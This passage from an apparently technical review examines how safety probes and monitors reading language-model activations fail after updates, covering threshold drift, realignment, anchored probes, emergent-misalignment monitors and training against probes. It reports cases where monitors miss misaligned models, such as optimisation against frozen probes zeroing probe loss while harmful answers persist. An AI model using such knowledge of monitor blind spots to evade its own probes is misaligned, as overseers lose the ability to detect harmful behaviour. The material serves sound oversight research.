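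Training brought the refusals back but barely undid the edit. On average, it restored 0.4% of the weights' original strength along the edited direction, and less than 2% in every run. The models must have recovered refusal some other way, perhaps through circuits they already had. In the three Llama models, where the edit removed the direction completely, refusals rose from 8% or less to between 45% and 63%. A probe reading along that direction would probably have detected little of this recovery. Glass and colleagues suspect that the old direction no longer controls refusal in these models, but they did not test this by steering along it again.

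## Which checks notice the failure, and which do not

When fine-tuning restored refusal in the edited models, a probe along the old refusal direction would probably have detected little of the change, but a count of refusals showed it at once. Whether a failure is visible therefore depends on what the check measures and how large a change sets off an alarm. A failure is silent relative to a check if the reader's errors have changed by more than its owners would accept, while the check's result has stayed within the range they treat as normal.

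Duan calls the failure of stale probes "invisible without remeasurement". Remeasuring the wrong quantity can leave it just as invisible.

### A threshold can fail while AUC barely moves

Shire and Kim tested frozen probes on 16 public model updates, using two datasets for two of them, for 18 cases in total. They trained each probe on 4,000 harmful and benign prompts, set its threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and then ran the same test prompts through the updated model. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten cases and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. No AUC moved by more than 0.0058, so none of the 18 cases met Duan's criteria for a stale probe (an AUC drop of 0.05 or a final AUC below 0.70).

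| Update | False positives, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts caught, before → after | AUC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| OLMo-2 7B, base to first fine-tuned version | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, base models | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Tulu 3 8B, last training step | 0.9 | 83% → 81% | 0.987 → 0.987 |
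| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

(The first ratio is 17.4 and not 15 because it averages the ratios from many random splits of the prompts.)

Measures of overall similarity also missed the failure. For the Llama update, CKA between the old and new states was at least 0.993 at every layer, even though false positives tripled.

The count of ten probably overstates the risk for a typical update to a chat model. Eight of the ten come from Shire and Kim's first group of updates, which were mostly from base to chat models. They gave those chat models raw text without the usual chat template. For the second group, they used the templates and chose the updates by a rule fixed in advance, but the prompt format changed along with the weights in three of the nine updates. Only one of the other six changed the false-positive rate by a factor of two or more, and in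 that one the probe began to miss harmful prompts.

The increase in false positives also depends on the target rate. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten cases when the threshold was set for 1%, but in only five of them when it was set for 5%. In the other five, the rate rose to between 2.1 and 3.2 times its old value at the 1% threshold and between 1.6 and 1.8 times at the 5% threshold, so the rate still needs to be measured again with a looser threshold.

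A team also cannot assume that a small update is safe. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one Mistral model on three datasets for 25, 100 and 400 steps. The threshold error was largest after 25 steps on every dataset, although each result comes from a single training run.

### Rescoring stored prompts

A team that has kept the benign prompts it used to set the threshold can run them through the new model and count how many now exceed it. This needs no new labels. Shire and Kim also tested an estimate based on the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores before the update (μ₀, σ₀) and after it (μ₁, σ₁). If the scores are roughly normal and the threshold is T, the false-positive rate changes by a factor of

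[1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

In the earlier worked example, T is 2.33. If the benign mean rises from 0 to 1 and the spread from 1 to 1.5, the factor is about 19. The check raises an alarm if the factor is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

Shire and Kim compared several checks on 156 combinations of update and layer from the first group. In about 103 of these, the actual false-positive rate had changed by at least a factor of two.

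| Check | Damaged combinations flagged | Undamaged combinations cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUC rule, from Duan's criteria | 2% | 100% |
| Estimated rate | 92% | 90% |
| Count of stored benign prompts above the threshold | 94% | 89% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on benign scores | 97% | 54% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the whole distribution of scores before and after the update. It probably raises so many false alarms because it also responds to changes far from the threshold, which don't affect any decision.

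Only about ten of 1,000 stored prompts lie above a 1% threshold, so their count can easily vary by three or so by chance. The estimate uses all 1,000 scores but assumes a particular shape for their distribution. In practice the two methods did about equally well.

Checks that use only benign prompts would not catch every failure. In the worked example, a 60° rotation about the benign centre, with equal noise in all directions, leaves the benign scores unchanged. The estimated factor is therefore 1, even though detection falls from 75% to 20%. The AUC check catches this failure because AUC drops from 0.983 to 0.856. Shire and Kim's updates mostly preserved the ranking, which favours a check on benign scores. Many of Duan's personal-data probes lost their ranking, and a benign-only check might have missed some of those failures. A team therefore needs both an AUC check and a benign-score check,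 or one check that directly measures true and false positives at the threshold.

When the false positive rate has changed, the same stored prompts can be used to set a new threshold. In all nine cases of the first group, this returned the rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target, but it didn't always restore detection. After the Mistral update with the largest rise, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts with its new threshold, compared with 40% before the update.

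Shire and Kim fitted realignment maps for 27 updates and fine-tunes. AUC stayed high in all of them, but a general linear map left the false-positive rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27. A map restricted to rotations and reflections left it off by that much in 13. A realigned probe can therefore pass the AUC test that Duan used to judge repairs and still need a new threshold.

### Errors that show up in traffic

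A large increase in false alarms is easy to notice. One probe flagged 5% of XSTest's safe prompts on the Mistral base model, and 48% after that model became a chat model. If a probe like that blocked requests in a product, users would complain, and anyone reviewing the flagged requests would find them harmless.

After the update from version 0.1 to 0.2 of the Mistral chat model, the probe caught half as many harmful prompts as before. User complaints wouldn't reveal this, because people whose harmful prompts get through have no reason to report it. The number of flagged requests would change. Suppose that 1,000 of a million requests are harmful. Before the update, the probe would flag about 9,990 harmless requests and 738 harmful ones, and afterward about 550 and 365. A team could easily mistake the drop in the total, from roughly 10,700 to 900, for an improvement.

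With the 60° rotation, the total number of alarms drops by only 5%, because false alarms stay at 9,990 while correct ones fall from 750 to 200. Ordinary variation in what users ask could hide a change of that size.

Adjusting a threshold using live traffic is risky for the same reason. One method keeps the share of flagged requests constant across the update. In Shire and Kim's tests, it worked well when 1% of traffic was harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5% after the update, probes with adjusted thresholds caught only 20% to 32% of harmful prompts.

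It is unclear how often updates make probes miss more. By Shire and Kim's definition, this happened in only one of the 18 cases. It happened in two more when they read each prompt's last token instead of averaging over the user's message. They also chose a new layer for each probe in that variant, so the token position may not fully explain the difference.

### Confidence

Measuring average confidence requires neither labels nor stored prompts, but it can miss a complete reversal of a probe's predictions. A logistic probe converts its score s into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^−s), and its confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p, which depends only on how far s is from zero. If every score were 2 or −2 and an update flipped all the signs, every prediction would reverse but average confidence would stay at 88%.

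In simulations by Sahoo and colleagues, a toxicity probe's AUC fell to chance while its mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Its confidence was above 0.8 on 72% of its wrong answers. When the probe was 90% confident, it was right 56% of the time.

The paper attributes the collapse to a movement of about 1°, but that angle is wrong for the random noise in its main simulation. The noise vector is about 60% as long as the state, and in 896 dimensions it is almost perpendicular to the original state, so the state turns by about arctan(0.6), or 31°. The 1° figure fits another of the paper's simulations, which adds one fixed vector of length 0.02 to every state.

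The experiment doesn't show that tiny updates destroy probes or that a 31° rotation is always harmful. Tsatsos measured rotations of up to 35° between the safety directions of real models, with little loss of AUC. The simulated noise does more damage because it is independent for each input. Sahoo and colleagues list the size of real drift as an open question.

Their point about confidence is better supported, because it follows from how a probe calculates confidence. But whether the failure is silent still depends on the alarm a team uses. Confidence in a two-way choice lies between 0.5 and 1, so its average over 2,000 test comments has a standard error of at most 0.006. A drop of 0.12 is far larger than chance would produce, and a team with an alarm set to detect small changes in mean confidence would have noticed it. The team still couldn't have identified the cause, because halving every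 score also lowers confidence and leaves AUC unchanged.

### Trait directions as a check on the model

AUC and score distributions test whether a reader still works. Separate tests can check whether training has changed the model's own behaviour or values. Even a reader that works perfectly may not detect such a change, because it may measure something else.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, looked for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Their method has three steps:

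1. On the starting model, find directions for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence.
2. Every ten training steps, run 115 neutral prompts through the model and measure how far the average state has moved along each direction.
3. Feed the seven movements to a predictor of the share of misaligned answers, and raise an alarm if it predicts more than 6%.

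The researchers trained a separate predictor for each of four models, using runs on four datasets, and tested it on three other datasets. Across 468 checkpoints, the predictors had an AUC of 0.989, missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the safe ones. A predictor that used only the training loss missed 47% of the dangerous checkpoints, and one that used only the total distance moved missed 24%. The choice of traits also mattered, since a predictor that used seven directions for style and tone, such as formality and humour, missed 37%.

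The monitor saves effort but gives little advance warning. In 16 of 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm at the same checkpoint at which the model's answers crossed the 6% threshold. It raised the alarm earlier in four runs and later in the other four.

The monitor also failed when training started from a model that was already misaligned. It never raised an alarm, and retraining the predictor didn't give a good balance between misses and false alarms. A likely reason is that the monitor measures movement away from the starting model, and a model that begins misaligned and stays that way may not move much.

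The monitor's threshold also transfers poorly. On fully fine-tuned models, rather than ones trained with a LoRA adapter, its AUC was still 0.93, but it missed 22% of dangerous checkpoints at the old threshold. On a larger Qwen model, without refitting, it missed all of them. The monitor's own trait directions stay fixed as the model changes, so it needs data on how readings along them change in similar training runs.

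In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels tried to predict, before training, how direct preference optimisation (DPO) would change the values of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They measured differences in activations on the DPO data and took the dot products of these differences with directions for various values. The dot products predicted the value changes with a rank correlation of 0.741.

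This could let developers inspect a dataset before they train on it. But Sun and colleagues found that most of the change came from the model refusing less often, and they suspect their method was mainly detecting this drop in refusals. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that the method can track many separate values.

### Behavioural tests

Testing the model's answers does not depend on its internal coordinates, but it is hard to know how small a change the test can detect. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured this by asking each model every question twice. Any difference between a model's two sets of answers is noise.

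The main test has 30 questions about whether a model would turn down extra resources, access or influence. Each question has six wordings, and another language model classifies the answers. The test can reliably detect a change of about 3 percentage points in the best conditions and 6.5 to 11 points in noisier ones. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. A better classifier would help little, since most of the noise comes from the tested models.

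Kaplan then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers, on 6,000 medical questions with varying shares of harmful advice. The table shows the percentage-point change in aligned answers compared with training on correct advice only. The last row shows how far the model's internal reading for power-seeking moved, measured with the trait directions of Nghiem and colleagues.

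| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change with reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Change with reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Internal reading, as a share of its full movement | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

With 75% harmful training data, the change was undetectable in the test with reasoning on and obvious with reasoning off, although the weights were identical. A few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of it. The model doesn't seem to have been concealing bad intentions, because its written reasoning was about as well aligned as its answers. Kaplan suggests that the training data, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly, or that reasoning lets its earlier safety training take effect.

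An average over many traits can also hide a change in one of them. In a preliminary run, the average score across seven traits didn't change detectably after fully harmful training, even though the self-interest score fell by about 18 points.

The internal reading picked up the change in both cases, but it was not specific to harm: training on correct advice alone shifted it, and the harmful content added a further shift about half as large. An alarm from internal readings therefore needs a comparison with harmless training of the same length, and a behavioural test that finds no problem covers only the settings it tested.

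### Causal tests

A reader of internal states may keep giving the same output while the model begins to use the underlying feature differently. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) describes such a case in OLMo-2-32B. It examines a direction for valence, roughly how good or bad something is, at four stages of training. The direction hardly moved after pretraining, but its effect on the model's choices grew markedly during DPO. A frozen probe along that direction might have passed every accuracy test without revealing that change.

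To detect this failure, researchers have to intervene on the direction the probe reads, both before and after continued training, and compare the effects. The results can mislead. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) removed the direction a probe had found and fitted a new probe to what remained. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case, because the information was also present in other directions. If removing one direction has no effect, the model may therefore still be using the same information from elsewhere. When Jiang removed the information more thoroughly, by repeatedly finding and deleting directions, some representations that had seemed irrelevant turned out to account for most of the model's performance on the task.

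A probe may also rely on features that matter little to the model. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), researchers removed features from a model answering true-or-false questions. Removing features that ranked highly for both the probe and the model changed 13% to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. Yet the probe-only features had a much larger effect on the probe's reading. An update could therefore disturb a probe badly without much effect on the model's answers, or the reverse.

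Adding a direction can also push a feature to values that never occur naturally. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) recommends measuring how far outside the normal range the intervention goes.

### What each check can detect

The table compares results from before and after an update. In the table, a shift moves all scores equally, and a rotation is large enough to reduce the separation between classes. Some entries follow from the worked examples and definitions because no experiment has tried every check on every kind of change.

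| Check | Shift | Rotation | Repurposing | Erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | Unreliable: it can rise or fall | Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| AUC of the frozen probe on stored labels | No | Yes | Only if the stored inputs include those the feature now treats differently | Yes, but it looks the same as rotation |
| Distribution of benign scores | Yes | Only if the benign scores move or spread | Only if the affected inputs are in the stored set | Often not, if only the harmful inputs change |
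| AUC of a refitted probe, compared with the frozen one | No: both stay high | Yes: only the refitted probe does well | Yes, if the labelled inputs cover the change and another direction separates them | Yes: both do badly, unless the information survives in a nonlinear form |
| Behavioural tests | No: the model may behave as before | No, for the same reason | Only if behaviour changes in the settings tested | Only if the tested behaviour needed the information |
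| The same causal intervention on both versions | Usually not | Yes, if the old direction loses its effect | Partly: it shows a changed effect but not which inputs activate the feature | Partly: a lost effect can also mean that the model uses another direction |

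## Repairing a reader, or keeping it valid from the start

When an update has only shifted a probe's scores, the probe's owners can reset its threshold using stored benign prompts. A probe that no longer ranks inputs correctly needs new weights, or a map from the new states back to the old coordinates. Owners can also prepare for an update by building a reader that depends less on the model's coordinates, training the model to stay readable, or keeping the old encoder for the reader to use.

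### Refitting on stored examples

The most direct repair is to run labelled examples through the updated model and fit w and b again. Many old labels remain valid because they don't depend on the model. For example, a prompt that asks for help with a weapon does so whichever model receives it, so refitting a probe for such requests takes one pass over the stored prompts and no new labelling. Labels for a model's own conduct, such as whether it lied, are harder to reuse because the updated model may give different answers. A team may also lack the examples, perhaps because it received only the finished probe or had to delete private data.

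In *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained language models on sequences of classification tasks, then froze everything except the output layer and retrained that layer to measure how much accuracy refitting could recover. Average accuracy rose from 11% to 75% after plain sequential training, and from 41% to 95.6% after training with a distillation method called L2KD. The second result is close to the 96.4% reached by models trained on all the tasks together.

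The loss that remained after plain training was about 44 points on one dataset of sentences labelled by the relations they describe, and close to zero on another. The overall figures are optimistic because the researchers adapted the output layer separately before testing each task. A more realistic version, with about one stored example per class, gained an average of 24 points in four tests on a small Llama model.

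### Realignment without labels

Realignment needs no labels, but it does need the old model, or a stored record of its activations:

1. Choose a varied set of unlabelled inputs x₁, …, xₙ.
2. Run them through both versions of the model and record h_old(xᵢ) and h_new(xᵢ) at the layer the probe reads.
3. Find the matrix A and offset c that minimise the sum of ‖A h_new(xᵢ) + c − h_old(xᵢ)‖² over all the inputs.
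4. Apply the old probe to A h_new + c.

The result is still a single linear probe on the new states, with weights Aᵀw and offset w · c + b, so running it takes no more compute than running the old one. The same map works for every linear probe at that layer. Most of the work is in fitting the map. For a state of 3,584 numbers, A has 12.8 million entries, and with fewer than 3,584 input pairs, many different matrices fit the data perfectly. The fit then needs an extra rule for choosing among them, such as a preference for small entries.

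Duan fitted a separate map for each model, update and layer, using prompts outside the test set. Duan had planned more demanding repairs for probes the maps couldn't restore, starting with recalibrated scores and ending with full retraining on labels. The maps met Duan's criterion for every degraded probe, so the experiment doesn't show how much better the other repairs would have been.

A stricter version allows only a rotation. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) describes how to carry a classifier's head from one network to another this way. Adapted to a probe, the method first subtracts the average state, μ_old or μ_new, from each set of activations. It then computes

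M = Σ (h_old − μ_old)(h_new − μ_new)ᵀ

and factors M into U S Vᵀ by singular value decomposition, a standard matrix routine. The best rotation is R = U Vᵀ (strictly, it may include a reflection). The probe's new weights are Rᵀw, and its new offset is b + w · μ_old − (Rᵀw) · μ_new. Leaving out the last two terms would shift every score by a constant.

The free map can also undo stretching and shearing, which is why it fully restored Dingeto's probes when a rotation recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. But least squares pulls uncertain predictions towards the average. If the map explains 80% of the variance in the benign scores, their spread shrinks to √0.8, or 89%, of what it was, and a probe set to flag 1% of benign inputs flags only about 0.5%. A rotation can't shrink the states as a whole, which may partly explain why Shire and Kim found that free maps disturbed the false-positive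 rate more often than rotations did.

### What realignment assumes

With ordinary least squares, fitting A and c and then applying the old probe gives exactly the same result as training a new linear probe on the new states with the old probe's scores as labels. Realignment therefore treats any difference between the new state and the old one as an error to undo.

That assumption is harmless if the model has only moved its information, but if the model has learned something new, the map removes as much of it as possible. Suppose the old model didn't recognise a coded request as harmful and the new one does. Realignment still pushes the probe's score towards the old, low one. A refitted probe can also use the clearer separation that Tsatsos found in every successor model, whereas nothing in the realignment leads the old probe to use it.

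The same assumption can hide repurposing. In the earlier weapons example, an update makes a feature, F, respond to history questions about weapons as well as to requests for help. Suppose another feature, G, is now active only on the history questions.

| Input | Old F | New F | New G | New F − new G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for help with weapons | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| History question about weapons | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
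| Anything else | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A free map can learn to subtract G from F, which restores the old reading on every input. This is good for a misuse detector, which is meant to classify requests. But it is misleading in a reader meant to show what the model itself treats as dangerous, because the realigned reading stays the same even though F has a new meaning.

Whether the map hides the change depends on the inputs used to fit it. If they included no history questions, G would always be zero and fitting wouldn't make the map subtract it, so the repaired probe would flag history questions. A team can test for this by leaving whole topics out of the fit and checking the map's errors on them. With a pure relocation, those errors should also be small, provided that the remaining topics cover the relevant directions. The team can also try fitting a rotation. Subtracting G from F takes weights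 of length √2, but a rotation keeps the probe at its original length of 1, so it can't reproduce the old reading exactly. A failed rotation is only a hint of such a change, because ordinary stretching also makes a rotation fail.

A reader's success through a map is weak evidence that the two models represent the same things. Evidence for this comes from model stitching, in which researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained adapter. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) successfully stitched networks trained on entirely different tasks and kinds of data into image classifiers, and even succeeded with clustered random noise. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes such results to the standard method, which does not account for which differences between inputs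 each network ignores. These results apply less directly to label-free realignment, which is a stricter test because the map has to match the old state of each input and not just produce the right final answer.

Learned maps can also connect different models, though each new pair of models needs its own map. *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues, 2025) used such maps to transfer steering directions for refusal and for removing backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) applies the approach to a probe for hallucinated answers.

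### Describing an input by its distances to others

Anchored representations, also called relative representations, avoid the map by changing what the probe reads. The team chooses a fixed set of reference inputs, called anchors, and describes every other input by how far its state lies from theirs. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, measure the angle between two states:

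s(u, v) = arccos( u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) )

With 300 anchors, each input becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the size of the model. The researchers fit a linear probe to these lists on one model, run the same anchors through another model, and apply the probe unchanged. Their main version joins the states from all layers into one long vector before measuring the angles, so they don't have to match layers between models.

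Moving to a new model requires running it once on the anchors, without labels. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers each, so comparing one state with 300 anchors takes about 39 million multiplications, while an ordinary probe on one layer takes 4,096. That is still few compared with the billions the model performs for each token.

Rotating all the states or multiplying them by the same number preserves the angles between them, but shifting them or stretching them unevenly can change those angles. The method therefore assumes that the angles between inputs' states are similar in the two models. Repurposing a feature breaks this assumption by moving some inputs closer to others, so an anchored probe is more likely to misread the feature than to hide the change.

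In the October 2026 results, anchored probes often transferred well between independently trained models. Those that predicted the correct answers to general-knowledge questions from the MMLU benchmark had an AUC of 0.962 both on their own model and on others. These figures are for probes chosen by how well they transferred among the other available models, without using labels from the new one. Ordinary probes performed at chance when moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have states of the same size. When anchored probes for detecting unsafe responses were transferred, their AUC fell from 0.949 to 0.864 on one dataset and from 0.875 to 0.836 on another.

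The transfer sometimes failed even though the information was there:

- On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, probes from every other model performed near chance on Llama-3.2-3B, while that model's own probe worked well.
- Probes that predicted whether a model would solve a maths problem had an AUC of 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, against 0.79 for a probe trained on that model.
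- A probe moved from a 1-billion-weight Llama model to a 70-billion-weight one reached 0.948, close to the larger model's own 0.960. In the opposite direction, transfer was near chance.

Bakker and Louizos note that transfer tends to be worse to models that do badly on the task. The loss can also be larger when measured at a fixed false-positive rate than when measured by AUC. In one test, probes predicted the correct answer to a question about whether a response was safe. Moving them to another model lowered AUC from 0.941 to 0.840 and the share of positives caught at a 10% false-positive rate from 82% to 61%.

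To test updates to a single model, the researchers trained probes on XSTest and then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models to refuse harmful requests. The table shows the change in AUC after fine-tuning on 512 examples.

| Model and update | Ordinary probe | Anchored, one layer | Anchored, six layers joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, LoRA | −0.080 | −0.040 | −0.036 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, QLoRA | −0.098 | −0.071 | −0.033 |
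| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | −0.051 | −0.065 | −0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, QLoRA | −0.058 | −0.075 | −0.012 |

Joining the layers may explain more of this advantage than the anchors do. In the fairest comparison, between the two single-layer probes, the anchored one did better on the smaller model but worse on the larger. An ordinary probe that reads all six layers together would settle the question, but the experiment did not include one. The ordinary probes also lost far more here than Duan's did on XSTest, so results for one dataset clearly depend on the details of the fine-tuning.

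The anchors' states in this experiment came from the old model. Comparing a new state with stored old ones is a fixed calculation on the new state, so the probe was still a frozen reader and a rotation could still make it inaccurate. Running the anchors through the updated model as well would cancel a pure rotation exactly. In practice, this roughly halved the worst single-layer loss on the 7B model, from 0.130 to 0.067, but increased the loss for the joined layers on the 3B model after LoRA training on 512 examples, from 0.036 to 0.065. The updates had evidently changed how inputs relate to each other, not just the coordinates.

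### Training the model to stay readable

None of these repairs can recover erased information. The extra objective in Dingeto's Pythia-160M experiment belongs to a July 2026 method for preventing that loss, called RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors). It adds a second term to the training loss:

total loss = language-modelling loss + λ × head loss

The head loss measures how badly small linear heads predict chosen content from the state at one layer, and λ sets its weight. The heads and the model train together, so the heads keep fitting the model as it changes. The correct answers come from outside the model, for example from checking whether a given word occurred in the last 64 tokens. Dingeto judges the result with newly fitted probes, because a head and a model trained together could depend on each other in ways no other reader could use.

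The table gives results for Pythia-160M. Loss is in nats, and an increase of 0.01 means the model typically gives the correct next token about 1% less probability.

| Words to keep readable | Head loss | λ | Increase in language-modelling loss | AUC of a new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.77–0.80 |
| 8 | Naive | 1.0 | 0.047 | 1.00 |
| 64 | Naive | 1.0 | 0.064 | 0.95–0.97 |
| 64 | Balanced | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.97–0.99 |
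| 512 | Balanced | 1.0 | 0.14–0.20 | 0.97–0.99 |

For 64 words, the balanced version's harm to the model's predictions is too small to distinguish from zero (the 95% interval runs from −0.015 to 0.034). For 512 words, the harm is serious, with the model giving the correct token roughly 13% to 18% less probability. Part of that increase may come from λ, which is larger in the 512-word row.

With 512 words, the naive version failed completely. Its training loss fell as if it were working, but new probes found nothing readable. Most of these words are rare, so a head could get a low loss by always predicting that a word was absent. For a word in 1% of passages, a head that always predicts a 1% chance has an average loss of 0.056 nats, compared with 0.693 for one that always predicts 50%. Dingeto fixed this by giving more weight to the passages that contained the word.

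Applying the head loss occasionally during fine-tuning can limit the fading Dingeto saw after removing it. When Dingeto applied it at every tenth step, new probes reached 0.85 and 0.90 on two groups of the chosen words, compared with about 0.80 without it. Dingeto ran this only once and didn't measure its effect on language-modelling loss.

RECAP prevents erasure of the chosen content, but it doesn't keep the coordinates fixed, so an outside probe may still need refitting. The model also may not use the content that the heads can read, since replacing the state at the layer where they read it barely changed the model's behaviour. The targets were words, which a program can check. A broader property, such as whether a plan would harm someone, would need reliable labels throughout training, and no experiment has tested whether RECAP works as well for such properties.

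### Probes as a training signal

RECAP trains a model to make content readable, whatever the content is. Developers can also train a model to improve a probe's score, for example by rewarding states that the probe reads as harmless. This puts much more pressure on the probe than ordinary fine-tuning does, because the training objective depends directly on the probe's output.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares frozen probes with ones refitted after every update to the model. With frozen probes, the training loss went to zero, but the average harmfulness of the models' answers stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, an ICML 2026 paper, reports the same failure and notes that harmfulness was still linearly readable in the models' states.

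Refitting kept the signal useful, and harmful answers became much less common. Each refit reused the same 1,500 labelled responses, so it needed extra computation but no new labels. Newly fitted linear probes could still detect harmfulness in the trained models, with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 before training. In a separate experiment on honesty, a Qwen model's score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of probes.

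The models openly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. More often they reinterpreted a request as something innocent or produced broken text, which isn't quite what the developers might have wanted. A probe can mark an answer as undesirable without indicating what a good answer would be. The researchers also leave open whether the signal would hold up under stronger optimisation.

### Freezing the encoder with the reader

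Drift can't affect a reader whose encoder never changes. *LibContinual* (2025), a software library for learning tasks in sequence, describes a frozen encoder as the most direct way to keep old abilities stable. For a safety probe, a company would keep a copy of the old model alongside the new one, feed it the same text, and run the old probe on the copy's internal states. If the probe reads layer 20 of 28, this adds about 70% of the compute of a full pass through the old model for each token.

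The copy of the old encoder receives only the text. If the new model internally represents a statement as false but presents it as true, the copy has no access to that representation. A probe on the copy is therefore a separate text classifier and no longer reads the internal states of the model it is supposed to monitor.

A frozen encoder also limits what any reader can distinguish. If it gives two situations the same state, every reader attached to it must give them the same score, however much labelled data the reader is trained on. A newer model may have learned to tell those situations apart, for instance by recognising that one of two similar chemical procedures produces a toxin. An evaluator on the old encoder can't score the safe procedure higher unless that encoder's states reflect the difference.

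Experiments outside safety show that freezing an encoder can reduce performance. In *Gated Adaptation for Continual Learning in Human Activity Recognition* (2026), a system learned to recognise people's movements from wearable sensors, one person after another. Freezing the encoder reduced forgetting, but accuracy on newly learned people fell from 96.5% to 93.9%. *C-NAV* (2025), which trained agents to find new kinds of object, reports that freezing the whole encoder lowered performance across the learning stages.

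Kim and colleagues looked for the same trade-off inside language models by measuring how well the states separate the classes, without training any reader. On this measure, a frozen encoder by definition gains nothing from new tasks, and LoRA came between freezing and full fine-tuning. On a set of banking questions, later training reduced the separation of old classes by 1.9 points with LoRA and 3.7 with full fine-tuning, while learning a new task improved the separation of that task's classes by 2.7 points with LoRA and 6.1 with full fine-tuning. Across many settings, models that kept more old structure tended to gain less new structure, with an average correlation of −0.74. Some negative correlation is built in, because both quantities use the score measured just after learning a task, but the correlation was much weaker and less consistent for the models' own output layers.

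As a compromise, *C-NAV* therefore trains only some parts of the encoder and penalizes drift from the old features. The encoder needs to change more when the new material is further from the old. The activity-recognition researchers had a pretrained encoder that already suited their data fairly well, and they expect freezing to hurt performance more where the encoder is a poorer fit.

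## Values defined over a world-model that changes

A team can refit a misuse probe because the team already knows which requests are harmful. The right labels are harder to identify for a value readout, whose output helps determine what a system pursues. If the system's goal refers to things in its old world-model that the new one doesn't contain, someone has to decide what the goal now means. This question is easiest to state for an agent with a hand-written goal.

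### An agent that replaces its model of the world

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that models the world using a set of states, its ontology O₀. A utility function U assigns a number to each state. The agent then comes to believe that a different set of states, O₁, describes the world better. U assigns no numbers to the states in O₁, so the agent can't compare plans until it has translated U. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. In one of his examples, an agent has to keep a region at a certain temperature. Its classical physics defines temperature by the movement of atoms, but a quantum model may contain no clearly defined atoms.

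An agent could avoid the crisis by valuing only its sensory inputs, because the set of possible inputs stays the same whatever the agent believes about the world. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a universal agent, does this by maximising a reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because an agent's builders care about its effects on the world. The reward signal is only a proxy for those effects, and the agent may learn to manipulate the signal.

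His own solution is a map φ from new states to old ones. It can be uncertain, so φ(j | s) is the probability that the new state s corresponds to the old state j. The translated utility is then an average of old utilities:

U′(s) = Σⱼ φ(j | s) U(j)

A realignment map also runs from new states to old, but researchers fit it to pairs of activations from the same inputs. De Blanc's method uses no pairs and compares how the two models behave. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. For every action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The method looks for φ, and for a second map ψ from old states to new, that make these approximations as close as possible:

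- ψ T₀ˣ φ ≈ T₁ˣ
- φ T₁ˣ ψ ≈ T₀ˣ
- A₀ φ ≈ A₁ and A₁ ψ ≈ A₀

The first line reads from right to left. Translate a new state into old terms, use the old model to predict what action x will do, and translate the prediction back. The result should match what the new model predicts directly. De Blanc measures each mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is larger the worse one probability distribution approximates another, and minimises the total. (His printed formula for the total has an extra map in the observation terms, so the matrices there don't fit together. The conditions above follow his text.)

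### The corridor

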